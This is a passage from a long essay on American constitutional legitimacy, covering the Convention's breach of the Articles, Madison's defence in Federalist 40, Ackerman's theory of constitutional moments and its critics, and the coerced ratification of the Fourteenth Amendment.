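One defence of the threat is that Rhode Island had chosen to be a foreign country, and countries may tax or exclude foreign goods. But it was the other states that left, after promising never to change their agreement with Rhode Island without its consent. If they were entitled to leave, the sanctions were ordinary commercial pressure. If they weren't, they had used one breach of the agreement to extract consent to another, and the vote of 1790 would fail the test that the principal must be free to refuse.

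### Madison's defence in *Federalist* 40

Madison answered the charge that the Convention had exceeded its mandate in *Federalist, no. 40*, published in January 1788, while ratification was still undecided. He begins by interpreting the mandate. Congress had asked for "a firm national government" adequate to the country's needs, to be achieved by altering the Articles. Madison argues that an interpreter should give every part of such instructions some meaning if possible, and that if the parts conflict, the means should give way to the end. By these rules, if no alterations could have produced an adequate government, the delegates were right to put the government first.

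This argument would justify too much. Tom could defend buying Ruth's house by saying that her real aim was to have somewhere to live. People limit an agent's means because they don't trust him to do whatever he thinks will serve the end. Madison also lets the convention judge whether the means were adequate, so the agent decides when his own instructions have lapsed.

Madison's argument is stronger when he denies that the end and the means conflicted. The delegates could change the title, add new articles and alter old ones, and he challenges his critics to say at what point alteration became replacement. He also shows that many supposed novelties had precedents. The old Congress, for example, already acted directly on individuals in piracy cases and courts martial. By the end, though, he concedes that enlarging the old principles had given the new system "the aspect of an entire transformation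 of the old". Critics who could not say exactly where revision ends may still have recognized a complete transformation. The delegates probably had a vague mandate and read it as broadly as they could.

Madison then admits that the delegates breached their mandate. They had reported a plan that the people would confirm and nine states could put into effect, rather than one that needed the approval of every legislature. He spends one paragraph on this. He says it would be absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve, and recalls how Rhode Island, with a sixtieth of the population, had defeated the impost. He also notes that critics had hardly raised the objection, and treats them as having waived it.

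Neither answer is good. Unanimity may have been a foolish rule, but thirteen states had agreed to it, and it did not stop applying just because it had protected a small state against the rest. Newspaper critics also could not waive a right that belonged to Rhode Island's legislature.

Madison next argues that the delegates could only recommend a plan, which would have no force unless those to whom it was addressed approved it. He adds that a people cannot spontaneously act together to form a new government, so someone has to begin with "informal and unauthorised propositions". Committees without legal authority had begun the Revolution in the same way.

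This is a convincing defence of proposing something. It also sensibly answers the regress of procedures, because anyone may make a suggestion without first holding an election. But in Article VII the delegates went beyond suggesting. They set which bodies would decide and how many approvals would be enough, and they attached a penalty to refusing after the ninth approval. They could have sent the same text to Congress with a request to amend Article XIII first, but they didn't because that would very likely have failed.

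Madison claimed that popular approval would blot out earlier irregularities. In the less well-known first half of the same sentence, he says that the people's disapproval would destroy the plan "for ever". On Madison's account this was a fair bargain, since the people could cure the breach only if they could also reject the plan for good. In practice, ratification was final in every state, but a state that rejected the Constitution could vote on it again. Rhode Island's voters rejected it by more than ten to one, and two years later a convention had to reconsider it under threat. North Carolina's refusal lasted fifteen months. Rhode Island's disapproval never had the power Madison described, because it could not undo a constitution that nine other states had adopted.

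He also argues that even if the delegates had neither authority nor an excuse, people should be willing to take good advice from friends, since a sensible person takes it even from an enemy. Like Pendleton's argument in Virginia, this does not answer the charge that the delegates exceeded their authority.

### The dispute over illegality

Ackerman and Katyal accept the charge. Rakove reports that Ackerman calls the founding "flagrantly illegal" and holds that the Federalists earned legitimacy by winning the support of institutions and voters at each stage, an idea that Ackerman extends to later periods of American history. Klarman more mildly calls the convention "technically illegal", though he later titled his own book on the subject *The Framers' Coup*.

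Farris replies that the state legislatures approved the new procedure. Congress sent the Constitution to them rather than directly to the conventions, and asked them to call conventions "in conformity to the resolves" of the Philadelphia delegates, which included the nine-state rule. A legislature that called a convention therefore accepted that rule. If all thirteen did so, they had amended Article XIII by the method it required, and nine conventions could then lawfully ratify the Constitution. On this view, the North Carolina convention's no vote doesn't matter, because the state's legislature had already accepted the procedure.

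Three things would have to be true for this to work:

- Congress must have agreed to the change. Farris takes the unanimous vote of 28 September as approval, but Congress voted only to forward the document.
- A legislature that called a convention must have meant to let nine states proceed without the rest. Some legislators may have meant this. Others may only have wanted their own state to consider the proposal, and calling a convention was the only way on offer to do that.
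- Rhode Island must have gone along. Farris argues that its town meetings were in effect a convention to which the legislature had appointed every voter.

Farris's claim about Rhode Island is very hard to accept. Nine days before the state's vote, a writer who signed himself A Freeman complained in the *Providence Gazette* of 15 March 1788 that the legislature had devised a "novel mode" of deciding, by town meetings, when everyone knew that Congress had approved a convention of elected delegates. Farris accepts that the Constitution would have been illegal if even one legislature had withheld its approval, so his case depends on treating Rhode Island's refusal to follow the procedure as consent to it.

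Natelson's argument works much better for a later date. By May 1790 Rhode Island's legislature had called a real convention, which had ratified the Constitution, as had conventions in the other twelve states. Natelson notes that this should satisfy "even those who claimed the Articles governed". It nearly does, but the new government had by then been passing laws for more than a year, and Rhode Island consented under threat of sanctions. At most, its consent would make the Constitution lawful under the old rules from 1790. To make the Constitution lawful from 1788, that consent would have to apply retroactively to a time when Rhode Island's voters had just refused.

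Akhil Amar, Ackerman's colleague at Yale, avoids this difficulty by denying that Article XIII still bound anyone. In his view the Articles were a treaty among sovereign states. The states had broken it repeatedly, for instance by failing to pay what they owed to Congress, and under the law of nations a serious breach by one party freed the others to withdraw. Madison had used the same argument in Philadelphia. It has real support in the text of the Articles, which called the union a "firm league of friendship" and provided that each state kept its sovereignty. It also explains the Constitution's Article VII, since nine sovereign states could leave a broken treaty and make a new one that bound only themselves. Natelson's comparison with NATO, whose members can negotiate with each other outside the alliance, relies on a similar view.

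The treaty argument has several problems. The parties had called the treaty perpetual, and that word would mean little if any member could leave as soon as another fell behind on its payments, as nearly all of them had. The states also did not behave as though the treaty were over. They sent the Constitution through the old Congress, which declared it ratified in 1788 and set the date for the first elections. Green (2020), in *United/States*, also questions the history behind the argument. He holds that independence created the states and the United States at the same time, each depending on the other. That weakens the comparison with a treaty between established nations, though the states might still have agreed in 1781 to treat each other as sovereign, whatever their origins.

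Natelson has a further difficulty, because he also argues that the Declaration of Independence presented Americans as "one people" who could take power back from their agents in the states whenever they liked. The majority of a single people could presumably have bound Rhode Island in 1788, but Article VII left Rhode Island out until it consented. That fits much better with thirteen sovereigns, which a national majority could not bind.

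The treaty argument is probably the best legal defence of the founding, but it is still doubtful. It also fits awkwardly with Madison's claim that popular approval would blot out irregularities. If the Articles no longer bound anyone, the nine-state rule violated nothing and there was no irregularity to blot out. A defender can use one argument as a fallback for the other, but cannot use the ratifying votes as proof that the framers had acted lawfully all along.

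Both sides also have a stake in present-day politics. Ackerman and Katyal want to show that Americans have made legitimate constitutional changes outside the formal rules. Farris and Natelson are answering people who oppose a new constitutional convention on the ground that the last one exceeded its mandate. These motives don't make any of them wrong, but they may explain why one small state's town meetings still get so much attention.

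### Who could not vote

Madison wrote that the plan would go "to the people themselves". Most of those who could vote for delegates were white men with some property. New York dropped its property requirement for the occasion and let all free adult men vote, but most states did not. Women could not vote, except for some property owners in New Jersey, and neither could Native Americans living under their own nations. Free Black men could vote in some states.

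Enslaved people could not vote anywhere. The census of 1790 counted about 700,000 of them in a population of 3.9 million. The Constitution gave the states that held them a larger share of House seats by counting three-fifths of them, prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and required the return of those who escaped to another state. Voters in 1788 could perhaps forgive the delegates for ignoring the legislatures, since these were the voters' own institutions, but they had no standing to consent to these clauses on behalf of the people the clauses kept in slavery.

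## Ackerman's theory of constitutional moments

Bruce Ackerman's theory, unlike the arguments of Farris, Natelson and Amar, does not depend on the American founding having been lawful. He thinks Americans have since remade their constitution in much the same irregular way, after the Civil War and again during the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of regulation and welfare in the 1930s. He uses the term "constitutional moment" for a period in which mobilized citizens change the country's highest law outside the formal rules. In 2014 he extended the theory to the civil rights movement.

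### Ordinary politics and higher lawmaking

Ackerman describes the United States as a dualist democracy, with two kinds of lawmaking. In ordinary politics, representatives bargain and pass statutes while most people attend to their private affairs. On rare occasions, large numbers of citizens put those affairs aside to argue about basic principles. Their decisions become higher law, which an ordinary majority in Congress cannot override.

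*History "Lite" in Modern American Constitutionalism* (Flaherty, 1995) describes the two theories that Ackerman rejects. Monists hold that democracy gives full lawmaking power to whoever won the last general election, so a court that strikes down a statute has to explain why it is defying the voters. Rights foundationalists hold that a constitution exists above all to protect fundamental rights, whatever the voters want. A dualist like Ackerman can answer the monist by saying that the court is protecting a decision the people made with more care than they gave to electing the present Congress. He disagrees with the foundationalist because he holds that the people may change even fundamental rights if they mobilize and make clear that they are doing so.

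The New Republic's *New Deals*, a review of Ackerman's first book on the theory, objects that this division is too sharp. The framers expected careful deliberation in ordinary politics too, which is partly why they had state legislatures choose senators. Public engagement also varies by degree. Jacksonian democracy and the labour movement raised questions of principle without qualifying as constitutional moments. A sharp line can be useful even where the facts are continuous, as with a voting age, but someone has to decide where to draw it.

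### The five stages

Ackerman's theory has five stages, which Rakove lists as signaling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating. Rakove notes that Ackerman derives the pattern from the 1780s and then applies it to the 1860s and 1930s.

| Stage | What the movement must do | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Signaling | Win enough support, usually control of a branch of government, to put a basic change on the national agenda | It remains a protest or a lobby |
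| Proposing | Set out the change in a form that others can accept or reject | Its supporters cannot agree on what they have backed |
| Triggering | Force a decision that opponents cannot put off | Opponents block the decision, or win the election that was supposed to force it |
| Ratifying | Win that decision and overcome the institution that resisted | The institution holds out and the public sides with it |
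| Consolidating | Keep the gains through later elections, court rulings and changes of government | The next government undoes them |

Triggering is the least obvious of the five stages. At the founding, the state legislatures did this by calling ratifying conventions, after which each state had to give some answer on the proposed Constitution.

Ackerman also gives an example of failure, Ronald Reagan's attempt to change constitutional law in the 1980s. Landry (1992), in *Ackermania!*, works from an earlier four-stage version of the theory, in which public deliberation is the third stage. He reports Ackerman's view that Reagan's attempt did not get past that stage because too few people supported it. The Senate's refusal in 1987 to confirm Robert Bork, Reagan's most ambitious nominee to the Supreme Court, fits that reading.

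### The New Deal

Roosevelt won the presidency in 1932, during the Depression, and Congress quickly passed laws that went well beyond what the Supreme Court had allowed. The Court had held that Congress could regulate trade between states but not local production, and that freedom of contract prevented governments from fixing most wages. In Ackerman's theory, the election and the first wave of laws were the signal.

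The proposal took longer. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let the president approve codes that set wages, hours and trading rules for whole industries. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, but in 1934 the Democrats gained in both houses of Congress. The Court unanimously struck down the act's system of codes in May 1935. Congress then passed the National Labor Relations Act, which protected trade unions, and the Social Security Act, before the Court rejected a major farm programme the following January. In Landry's summary, the Court's rejection is part of the proposing stage. This makes sense, because voters could see from the rulings that the president's programme conflicted with the Constitution as judges then understood it.

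The election of November 1936 was the trigger. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states and about 61% of the vote. If he had lost, the constitutional moment would have ended. But it isn't clear that voters knew they were deciding a constitutional question. Roosevelt said little about the Court during the campaign, and the Democratic platform promised to seek a "clarifying amendment" if ordinary legislation proved insufficient. Under Article V of the Constitution, two-thirds of both houses of Congress normally propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states ratify it. A voter who read the platform could reasonably have expected any constitutional change to come that way.

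In February 1937 Roosevelt instead asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for each one over seventy who did not retire, up to six, a plan critics called court-packing. On 29 March the Court upheld a state minimum wage by five votes to four, although it had struck down a similar law by the same margin the previous June. In April and May it upheld the National Labor Relations Act and Social Security. In Ackerman's theory, these rulings were the ratification. The Senate shelved Roosevelt's plan in July.

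Justice Owen Roberts cast the deciding vote in the wage case privately in December 1936, after the election but before Roosevelt announced his plan. This timing counts against the popular story that Roosevelt frightened the Court into changing course. It suits Ackerman fairly well, since his argument depends on the voters having mattered more than the threat. But it doesn't prove that the voters influenced Roberts, who may simply have seen a legal difference between the two cases.

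The consolidation that followed was not smooth. The Republicans gained about eighty House seats in 1938, but Roosevelt won again in 1940 against an opponent who accepted much of the New Deal. By 1942 he had appointed most of the justices, and the Court unanimously let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. When the Republicans regained the presidency in 1953, they kept Social Security. Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* treats such acquiescence by an opposition party back in power as the last step in the theory.

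Landry reports that Ackerman is uneasy about relying on judicial appointments because debate over a nominee is less focused than debate over the text of an amendment, and because the method gives too much power to the president and too little to the states. Ackerman accepts the New Deal despite these defects because he thinks it had enough popular support.

### Why the founders must break the rules

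Ackerman (1984), in *The Storrs Lectures*, asks what revolutionaries should say once they have won. They took power by claiming to speak for the people without legal authority, so the next group of rebels can make the same claim against them. One obvious answer is permanent revolution, in which leaders keep ignoring legal forms because they never needed them before. The other is amnesia, in which the new rulers forget how they took power and jail anyone who breaks their laws. Ackerman thinks *The Federalist* offered a better solution by letting irregular assemblies speak for the people under well-defined conditions and otherwise accepting the legal government's authority.

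Ackerman defines a convention as an assembly whose legal right to propose a constitution is open to good-faith doubt, and which plans to have its proposal ratified in a way that departs from the old rules. The doubt is useful because founders who cannot prove their legal authority have to persuade people, and officials who oppose them have a respectable reason to resist. Resistance can come from any branch. Burnham notes in *Constitutional Moments and Punctuated Equilibria* that it came from President Andrew Johnson after the Civil War and from the Supreme Court in the 1930s. When an institution refuses to give way, the movement has to go back to the voters and, according to Burnham's summary, win more than one election in a row.

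Passing repeated tests is better evidence of support than winning a single vote. Suppose a movement without majority support has a one-in-five chance of winning any given election, because of a scandal or low turnout. Its chance of winning three in a row is less than 1% if the results are independent. They rarely are, because a winner can use public money and offices to help win again. If the first victory raises the later odds to one in two, the chance of winning all three is 5%, so three wins are still useful evidence of support. If the first victory gives the movement control of the courts, the newspapers and the vote count, winning the later elections adds almost no evidence.

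So the theory depends on opponents who could have won. In 1937 the justices had life tenure, the press was free and the Senate was willing to defeat a president who had just carried 46 states. But court-packing was still a threat, and private law requires that a principal be free to refuse. By that test, a court that gives way under threat has not ratified anything. The best reply is that the principal was the voters, not the judges, and nobody had threatened the voters of 1936. Threatening a court is a different wrong from threatening an electorate. But if the justices gave way out of fear, their change of course in 1937 is not further evidence of popular support.

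### Turning charisma into a constitution

Ackerman applied his ideas to other countries in *Revolutionary Constitutions* (2019), which covers India, South Africa, Italy, Poland, Israel, Iran and Charles de Gaulle's France, among others. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Nehru of the Arab Spring* lists the three paths by which, according to Ackerman, constitutions win legitimacy: revolutionary outsiders replace a regime, responsible insiders reform it, or elites construct a constitution without a mass movement. Ackerman's book is mostly about the outsiders.

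Charisma here means the authority that people grant to leaders and movements for what they did and suffered in a struggle. Nelson Mandela's 27 years in prison, for example, made it hard to doubt his commitment to the African National Congress. Hadas-Lebel (2019), in *The Making and Breaking of Constitutions*, describes four phases. During an insurgency, shared struggle binds followers to their leaders. The leaders then found a constitution, which people accept because they trust its makers. A succession crisis follows as that trust fades, especially once a new generation takes over. If the constitution survives the crisis, it is consolidated.

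The founders therefore have limited time to transfer their personal authority to institutions, which Ackerman calls the constitutionalization of charisma. Jawaharlal Nehru and the Congress party managed it in India, where the constitution came into force less than three years after independence. In Poland, the Solidarity trade union brought down communist rule in 1989 but had split into rival parties long before the country adopted a full new constitution in 1997.

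It is hard to say which founders count as charismatic. *Uncharismatic Revolutionary Constitutionalism* argues that the revolutions in Romania in 1989 and Tunisia in 2011 had no leader or movement behind them, and that such revolutions face a legitimacy crisis during the turmoil rather than at the succession. The Alexander Hamilton Society's article instead fits Tunisia into Ackerman's model by crediting it with two charismatic leaders. Whatever the source of its legitimacy, Tunisia's 2014 constitution lasted only until 2022, when President Kais Saied replaced it.

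Charisma can explain why people believe in a constitution, so it is a source of sociological legitimacy. Iran is a clear example in Ackerman's book, because Ayatollah Khomeini had as much charisma as any founder it covers. But a leader's courage in prison is not evidence of whether the electoral system he later drafts is fair.

### Objections to the history

Klarman (1992), in *Constitutional Fact/Constitutional Fiction*, was one of the first to criticize the theory at length, disputing both Ackerman's history and its usefulness. Kramer (1996), in *What's a Constitution for Anyway*, cites him among the critics who say that Ackerman reduces constitutional change to a few dramatic episodes, when much of it comes gradually, in one area of law after another. Kramer had made the same criticism but came to think it unfair, because Ackerman knows that constitutional law changes all the time and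 claims only that on three occasions a mobilized public consciously chose the change. Burnham, a political scientist, partly supports Ackerman. He finds six upheavals in American politics, about a generation apart, and agrees that Ackerman's three were by far the largest. Their size makes them a sensible choice for a historian but doesn't show that they had a kind of authority the others lacked.

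Kramer argues that the Supreme Court tends to follow election results anyway, so calling its new doctrine an amendment mostly changes the label. The label matters more when Ackerman draws broad principles from a moment and applies them elsewhere. For example, he defends the Court's 1965 decision protecting married couples' use of contraceptives by combining the founding's protection of liberty with the New Deal's acceptance of active government. Kramer objects that nobody enacted or even debated such principles as principles. The same difficulty would arise in private law, where a principal who approves a house purchase has not approved everything an agent might later infer from it. Similarly, it is a stretch to say that voters who plausibly approved Social Security in 1936 also approved a theory of privacy.

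Rakove objects to Ackerman's account of the founding itself. He accepts that the Federalists were willing to break Article XIII, but denies that they succeeded only through political victory. They could also draw on norms of constitution-making that Americans had developed since 1776. In Massachusetts, for example, a special convention had written the state constitution of 1780 and submitted it to town meetings. By those standards, state conventions were a better authority for a constitution than the legislatures that had approved the Articles. The framers thus broke Article XIII partly to follow a norm that many Americans already respected. Roosevelt had no comparable norm to appeal to in 1937, since Americans did not regard a threatened court as a better authority for ratifying constitutional change than three-quarters of the states.

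Ackerman can reply that the new norms did not settle the matter either. They didn't establish that nine states were enough, and the Federalists still had to win votes for their use of the norms. That is true, but 1787 remains a weaker precedent for Roosevelt than Ackerman wants. Rakove also points to James Madison's doubts, in *Federalist* 49 and 50, about going back to the people outside the regular amendment process.

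Michael McConnell (1994) raises a more damaging objection in *The Forgotten Constitutional Moment*, arguing that the end of Reconstruction and the national acceptance of segregation would also qualify as a constitutional moment. The events fit Ackerman's stages easily. Democrats opposed to Reconstruction won the House of Representatives in 1874. After the disputed presidential election of 1876, the Republicans kept the presidency and stopped using federal troops to protect the remaining Reconstruction governments in the South. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on discrimination in hotels and theatres in 1883, Congress repealed much of the law protecting Black voters in 1894, and the Court upheld segregated railway carriages in 1896. The new order lasted more than half a century. If it was higher law, the Court was wrong to declare school segregation unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board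 of Education* in 1954.

McConnell finds as many as eleven possible moments, according to Kramer. Ackerman apparently thinks the public was less intensely engaged in the other cases, and the law professor Mark Tushnet defends Ackerman's strict standard as a precaution against politicians who falsely claim to speak for the people. The precaution has some use today, since emptywheel's *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* (2026) reports that Donald Trump's supporters claim to be living through such a moment, and disputes their claim. But a strict standard is a safeguard only if someone fixes it in advance. A better reply to McConnell is that white Southerners won by terrorizing Black voters, so the people never had a free choice. This would exclude segregation, but it also casts doubt on 1936, when Southern states still kept most of their Black citizens from voting.

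Travis Crum (2022), in *The Lawfulness of the Fifteenth Amendment*, raises a smaller difficulty about dates. Ackerman treats the election of 1868 as the end of the Reconstruction moment, but Congress did not send the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred racial discrimination in voting, to the states until 1869, and it became law in 1870. So the change that gave Black men the vote nationwide falls outside the period in which, on his theory, the people were speaking. Ackerman could simply extend the moment by two years. He could also say, as he does about women's suffrage, that important amendments can come from less exceptional politics, but this is awkward because, as Crum shows, the Fifteenth Amendment had ratification problems of its own.

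### Amendments without a text

In *We the People*, Randy Barnett (2014) accepts much of Ackerman's history for the sake of argument but disputes that it produced amendments. He argues that under Article V, everyone can know how much support an amendment needs, when one has been proposed and what it says. Ackerman's process makes none of this clear. It has no stated threshold, and the president, Congress or the Court may start it. Ackerman also requires voters to choose self-consciously, but Barnett notes that fifty years after the civil rights era, specialists in constitutional law were unaware that it had amended anything. McGinnis (2014), in *Enduring Text vs Embedded Moments*, adds that judges need a text to apply to new cases.

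Ackerman's reply, in Balkinization's *For the Symposium on Bruce Ackerman, We The People, Volume Three* (2014), compares the Voting Rights Act of 1965 with the Twenty-fourth Amendment, which had banned poll taxes in federal elections a year earlier. The act followed mass protest, a presidential address and a long filibuster, during which the news was full of constitutional argument. The amendment passed Congress and the state legislatures with much less public involvement. This is good evidence that formal procedure doesn't guarantee popular engagement. But it doesn't answer the complaint about notice, because people who fought hard for the act may have believed they were getting only a statute, which a later Congress could repeal.

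Barnett also accuses Ackerman of counting only the mobilizations he likes. In the early 1970s, courts ordered school districts to bus children to other neighbourhoods to end segregation. In his book, Ackerman cites a poll in which 76% of Americans opposed busing and 18% supported it, and says the issue helped Richard Nixon win his landslide in 1972. Yet he describes this as the public withdrawing from the struggle over civil rights, not as a new limit on federal power. He could say that opponents of busing never turned their anger into a settled constitutional proposal that passed repeated tests. That answer would fit his stages, but such strong opposition is still hard to reconcile with his claim that the public withdrew.

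The New Republic's reviewer offers a simpler explanation of 1937, that the Court reinterpreted the old text for new conditions. The Constitution already let Congress regulate commerce between states, and in a national economy a strike at a Pennsylvania steel company affects the whole country. On this view, the New Deal needed no amendment. The explanation works best for commerce but is less convincing about the scale of the change. Ackerman is right that a Court that abandons several established doctrines within a few months is doing more than responding to new facts.

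Akhil Amar offers a simpler alternative to Ackerman's theory. According to Landry's summary, Amar holds that a majority of the people may amend the Constitution outside Article V, perhaps by national referendum. Because he thinks the majority must deliberate, he tentatively suggests that conventions may have to propose and ratify the change. This addresses several of Barnett's complaints, because voters would be given a text and a question and would know that 50% plus one was enough. But it drops the repeated tests, which are the best part of Ackerman's theory. A president could call a vote at the height of his popularity and change the Constitution before voters had time to reconsider. Amar's proposal also does not solve Zurn's regress of procedures.

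### Legitimacy or victory

Barnett asks what the word "constitutional" adds to the story of a movement that won. People obey the new rules because they are in force, and could stop obeying them when another movement wins. Historians have a related reaction. In *The strange career of the Reconstruction Amendments*, Foner does not seriously dispute Ackerman's account of Reconstruction as far as it goes, but says specialists would find it familiar without its distinctive vocabulary.

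The stages do provide evidence of public support that victory alone does not. When a movement wins several contested elections against opponents who hold office and can speak freely, that is strong evidence that people support it and could have rejected it. It is better evidence of sociological legitimacy than a single referendum, and much better than public silence.

Moral legitimacy needs a further premise, that the considered will of a mobilized people has a right to prevail. Ackerman accepts this premise for American constitutional law, even when the people's decision is unjust, arguing that the Constitution has always coexisted with serious injustice. Kramer replies that a country's failure to live up to its principles does not entitle a majority to abandon them. Barnett goes further and locates sovereignty in each individual, so rule by a majority or supermajority itself needs justifying.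 Ackerman answers in *De-Schooling Constitutional Law* that Barnett must then defend John Locke's political philosophy against later rivals such as John Rawls. This is a fair demand, but Ackerman must also defend his own premise about the people's will.

Segregation is the hardest case for Ackerman's theory. If it passed his tests, then a movement can pass them without having had any right to rule the people it subjected. If it failed because Black citizens could not safely vote or organize, then the theory needs a rule about who must be free to take part, and his five stages of political success don't include one.

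## The Fourteenth Amendment and ratification under pressure

The question of who must be free to take part also arises for the Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1866, a year after the Civil War. The amendment made almost everyone born in the United States a citizen, and it forbids states to deny anyone due process or the equal protection of the laws. A great many constitutional disputes are now about how to apply it. It was formally an amendment, not a founding, and its framers claimed to be following Article V. But several of the officially counted ratifications came from states that Congress had put under military government after their legislatures refused to ratify.

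### From proposal to proclamation

The abolition of slavery in December 1865 meant that Southern states would gain seats in the House, because all their Black residents would now count towards representation, instead of three-fifths of those enslaved. Contemporaries expected a gain of about fifteen seats. But these states let no Black man vote, and they had passed "Black Codes", labour and vagrancy laws that kept freed people in something close to slavery. When newly elected Southern members arrived in Washington that month, the Republican majority refused to seat them.

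This partial Congress proposed the Fourteenth Amendment in June 1866. The amendment received 120 votes in the House and 33 in the Senate, according to Colby's *Originalism and the Ratification of the Fourteenth Amendment* (2013). It would have needed 162 and 48 if the Southern members had been seated.

Tennessee ratified within weeks. Opponents hid to deny the legislature a quorum, and supporters had some of them arrested and dragged to the chamber, much as Federalists had done in Pennsylvania in 1787. Congress readmitted the state in July. The legislatures of the other ten former Confederate states all rejected the amendment, several unanimously. The legislators expected this to keep their states out of Congress, so their votes were good evidence of what their white voters wanted. Delaware, Kentucky and Maryland, which had stayed in the Union, also refused, and California's divided legislature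 did not act.

Republicans campaigned on the amendment in the elections of November 1866 and won by a landslide. In March 1867 Congress passed the first Reconstruction Act over President Andrew Johnson's veto. It denied that the ten states had any legal governments and placed them under military commanders. The way back into Congress, which Upham (2025) describes in *The “Black and Tan Conventions,” Diverse Originalism, and the Fourteenth Amendment*, had four steps:

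1. The army registered men of every race as voters, except for some former Confederates.
2. These voters elected a convention to write a state constitution that preserved Black men's right to vote.
3. The same electorate approved that constitution.
4. The legislature elected under it ratified the Fourteenth Amendment.

Meanwhile, two Northern states withdrew their ratifications, Ohio in January 1868 and New Jersey soon after, over its governor's veto. Article V does not mention withdrawal.

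By 20 July, six of the ten Southern states had ratified. That day, Secretary of State William Seward issued a proclamation that listed 29 ratifying states but noted doubt about whether Ohio and New Jersey could withdraw their ratifications. Without them he had 27, one short of the 28 required. The next day both houses of Congress declared the amendment adopted and listed the two states as having ratified, without mentioning their withdrawals. Georgia ratified that same day. Seward's second proclamation, on 28 July, included Georgia and mentioned the withdrawals without comment.

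### Which states had to count

There were 37 states in 1868, so ratification by three-fourths required 28. If the 11 states that had seceded did not count, it required 20 of the remaining 26. Before Nebraska joined the Union on 1 March 1867, it would have required 19 of the 25 loyal states.

| States counted | Total | Needed | Ratified | What the count depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, July 1868, ignoring the withdrawals | 37 | 28 | 30 | Five of the seven Southern states with new governments |
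| All, July 1868, accepting the withdrawals | 37 | 28 | 28 | All seven of those states, and Tennessee |
| Loyal states, mid-February 1867 | 25 | 19 | 19 | Ohio and New Jersey, which had not yet withdrawn |
| Loyal states, March 1867 | 26 | 20 | 20 | Massachusetts as well |
| Loyal states, July 1868, accepting the withdrawals | 26 | 20 | 20 | Every loyal state that had ratified and not withdrawn |

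If all 37 states count, the amendment needed Southern ratifications, and if withdrawals are valid, it had none to spare. Tennessee's irregular quorum would then be enough to defeat it. If only loyal states count, the withdrawals make no difference. Enough of those states had ratified before any withdrew, and by July 1868 enough others had ratified to replace the ones that withdrew.

### Leaving the seceded states out

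Some Republicans argued at the time that only loyal states should count towards ratification, and two modern scholars have revived the idea. Christopher Green argues that, for consistency, a state that is out of Congress should not count towards the ratification of amendments until Congress readmits it. In *America's Constitution* (2005), Akhil Amar calls his version "true-blue", after the Union army's uniforms. He cites a good precedent from February 1865, when Congress counted presidential electoral votes from only the 25 loyal states, even though Louisiana and Tennessee had sent some.

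If this is right, the amendment became law in mid-February 1867, before the Reconstruction Act, and the pressure on the South was legally irrelevant.

The official record does not support it, however. Seward used the full number of states when he proclaimed the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments, and as Crum notes, Congress never formally adopted the loyal count. Congress also did not act as though the Fourteenth Amendment had already been ratified. The Reconstruction Act postponed the Southern states' return until the amendment "shall have become a part of the Constitution". Green suggests that Congress was only waiting for some states' paperwork, which is possible but a little convenient for the theory. Lincoln had also warned in his last speech that a ratification by loyal states alone would be "questionable, and sure to be persistently questioned".

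Lincoln had fought the war on the theory that no state could leave the Union, which seems to imply that all of them still counted as states. Amar reasonably answers that secession could not remove Virginia's land and people from the United States, but Virginia's government could lapse, and Congress could then administer Virginia much as it administered western territories. But this doesn't explain why the people of Virginia should regard themselves as having agreed to the result.

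Green counts Tennessee because Congress had readmitted it. That again gives 20 of 26 states, but in February 1867 and without Nebraska. John Harrison, another legal scholar, objects that Tennessee's vote may itself have been coerced. Crum calculates that discarding the vote would delay adoption until June 1867, after the Reconstruction Act.

### Congress as the judge of republican government

Amar's second theory includes every state in the count for ratification. Under Article IV of the Constitution, the United States guarantees each state "a Republican Form of Government". Under Article I, each house of Congress judges the elections of its own members. He argues that a state could not be republican if it barred a quarter or more of its free men from voting. By that standard, South Carolina, where most of the population was Black, was an oligarchy. Congress could therefore refuse to seat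 its members and oversee the creation of a republican government. Congress could also require the state to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment, because the amendment dealt with the faults that had made the state unrepublican. Amar concedes that demanding an unrelated change, such as a tariff that helped Northern merchants, might have been an abuse.

He relies on *Luther v. Borden* (1849), a case about two rival governments in Rhode Island. The Supreme Court refused to choose between them and left the choice to Congress, whose decision would bind everybody else.

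Critics at the time accused Republicans of hypocrisy, since few Northern states let Black men vote either. Amar replies that Black residents were usually 2% or less of a Northern state's population, so excluding them was wrong but did not make the state an oligarchy. This reply works for Connecticut but less well for Maryland, which had stayed in the Union. Maryland was 22.5% Black, not far below Tennessee at just over a quarter, yet Congress never questioned whether it was republican. Women were an even larger excluded group. Amar answers that their husbands and fathers could be trusted to represent them, which is a poor answer from anybody who takes disenfranchisement seriously.

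A harder problem is that Seward had counted the ratifications of all-white Southern governments for the Thirteenth Amendment, and Congress had accepted his count. Anyone defending Congress has to explain why these governments were legislatures when they ratified that amendment but not when they rejected the Fourteenth. Amar says that Black voters would have supported abolition, so including them would only have enlarged the majority, whereas in 1866 their votes might have reversed the result. That is a sensible way to estimate what a fair vote would have produced, but if these governments lacked the authority to act for their states, probably reaching the same result did not give it to them.

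Amar also argues that a Southern state's willingness to ratify would show that it had sincerely returned to republican principles. But ratification is a bad test of sincerity because it was a condition of readmission, so an insincere legislature would ratify too. His argument that ratification bound the state is stronger, because a state could later amend its own constitution but could not repeal a federal amendment alone.

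The theory also gives a lot of power to whoever controls Congress. Colby imagines a party that wins a large majority and proposes to write the welfare state into the Constitution. When too many states refuse, the party excludes their members from Congress until they change their minds. He thinks this might formally satisfy Article V, but nobody would say that the people had agreed. Amar's requirement that the demand be related to republican government would rule out that example if Congress applied it honestly, but under *Luther* no court could force Congress to do so.

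### De facto governments and open irregularity

Harrison defends the ratifications but accepts that Congress may have had no right to create the new Southern governments. He argues that these governments could still bind their states because they were in actual control, and international law allows such a de facto government to do so even if it usurped power. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Texas v. White* (1869), when it treated many ordinary acts of the Confederate state governments as effective while refusing to recognize acts that supported the rebellion. Harrison also doubts that the threats extorted the ratifications. Even if they did, he argues, Article V contains no exception for duress, and peace treaties were binding even though the loser signed under compulsion.

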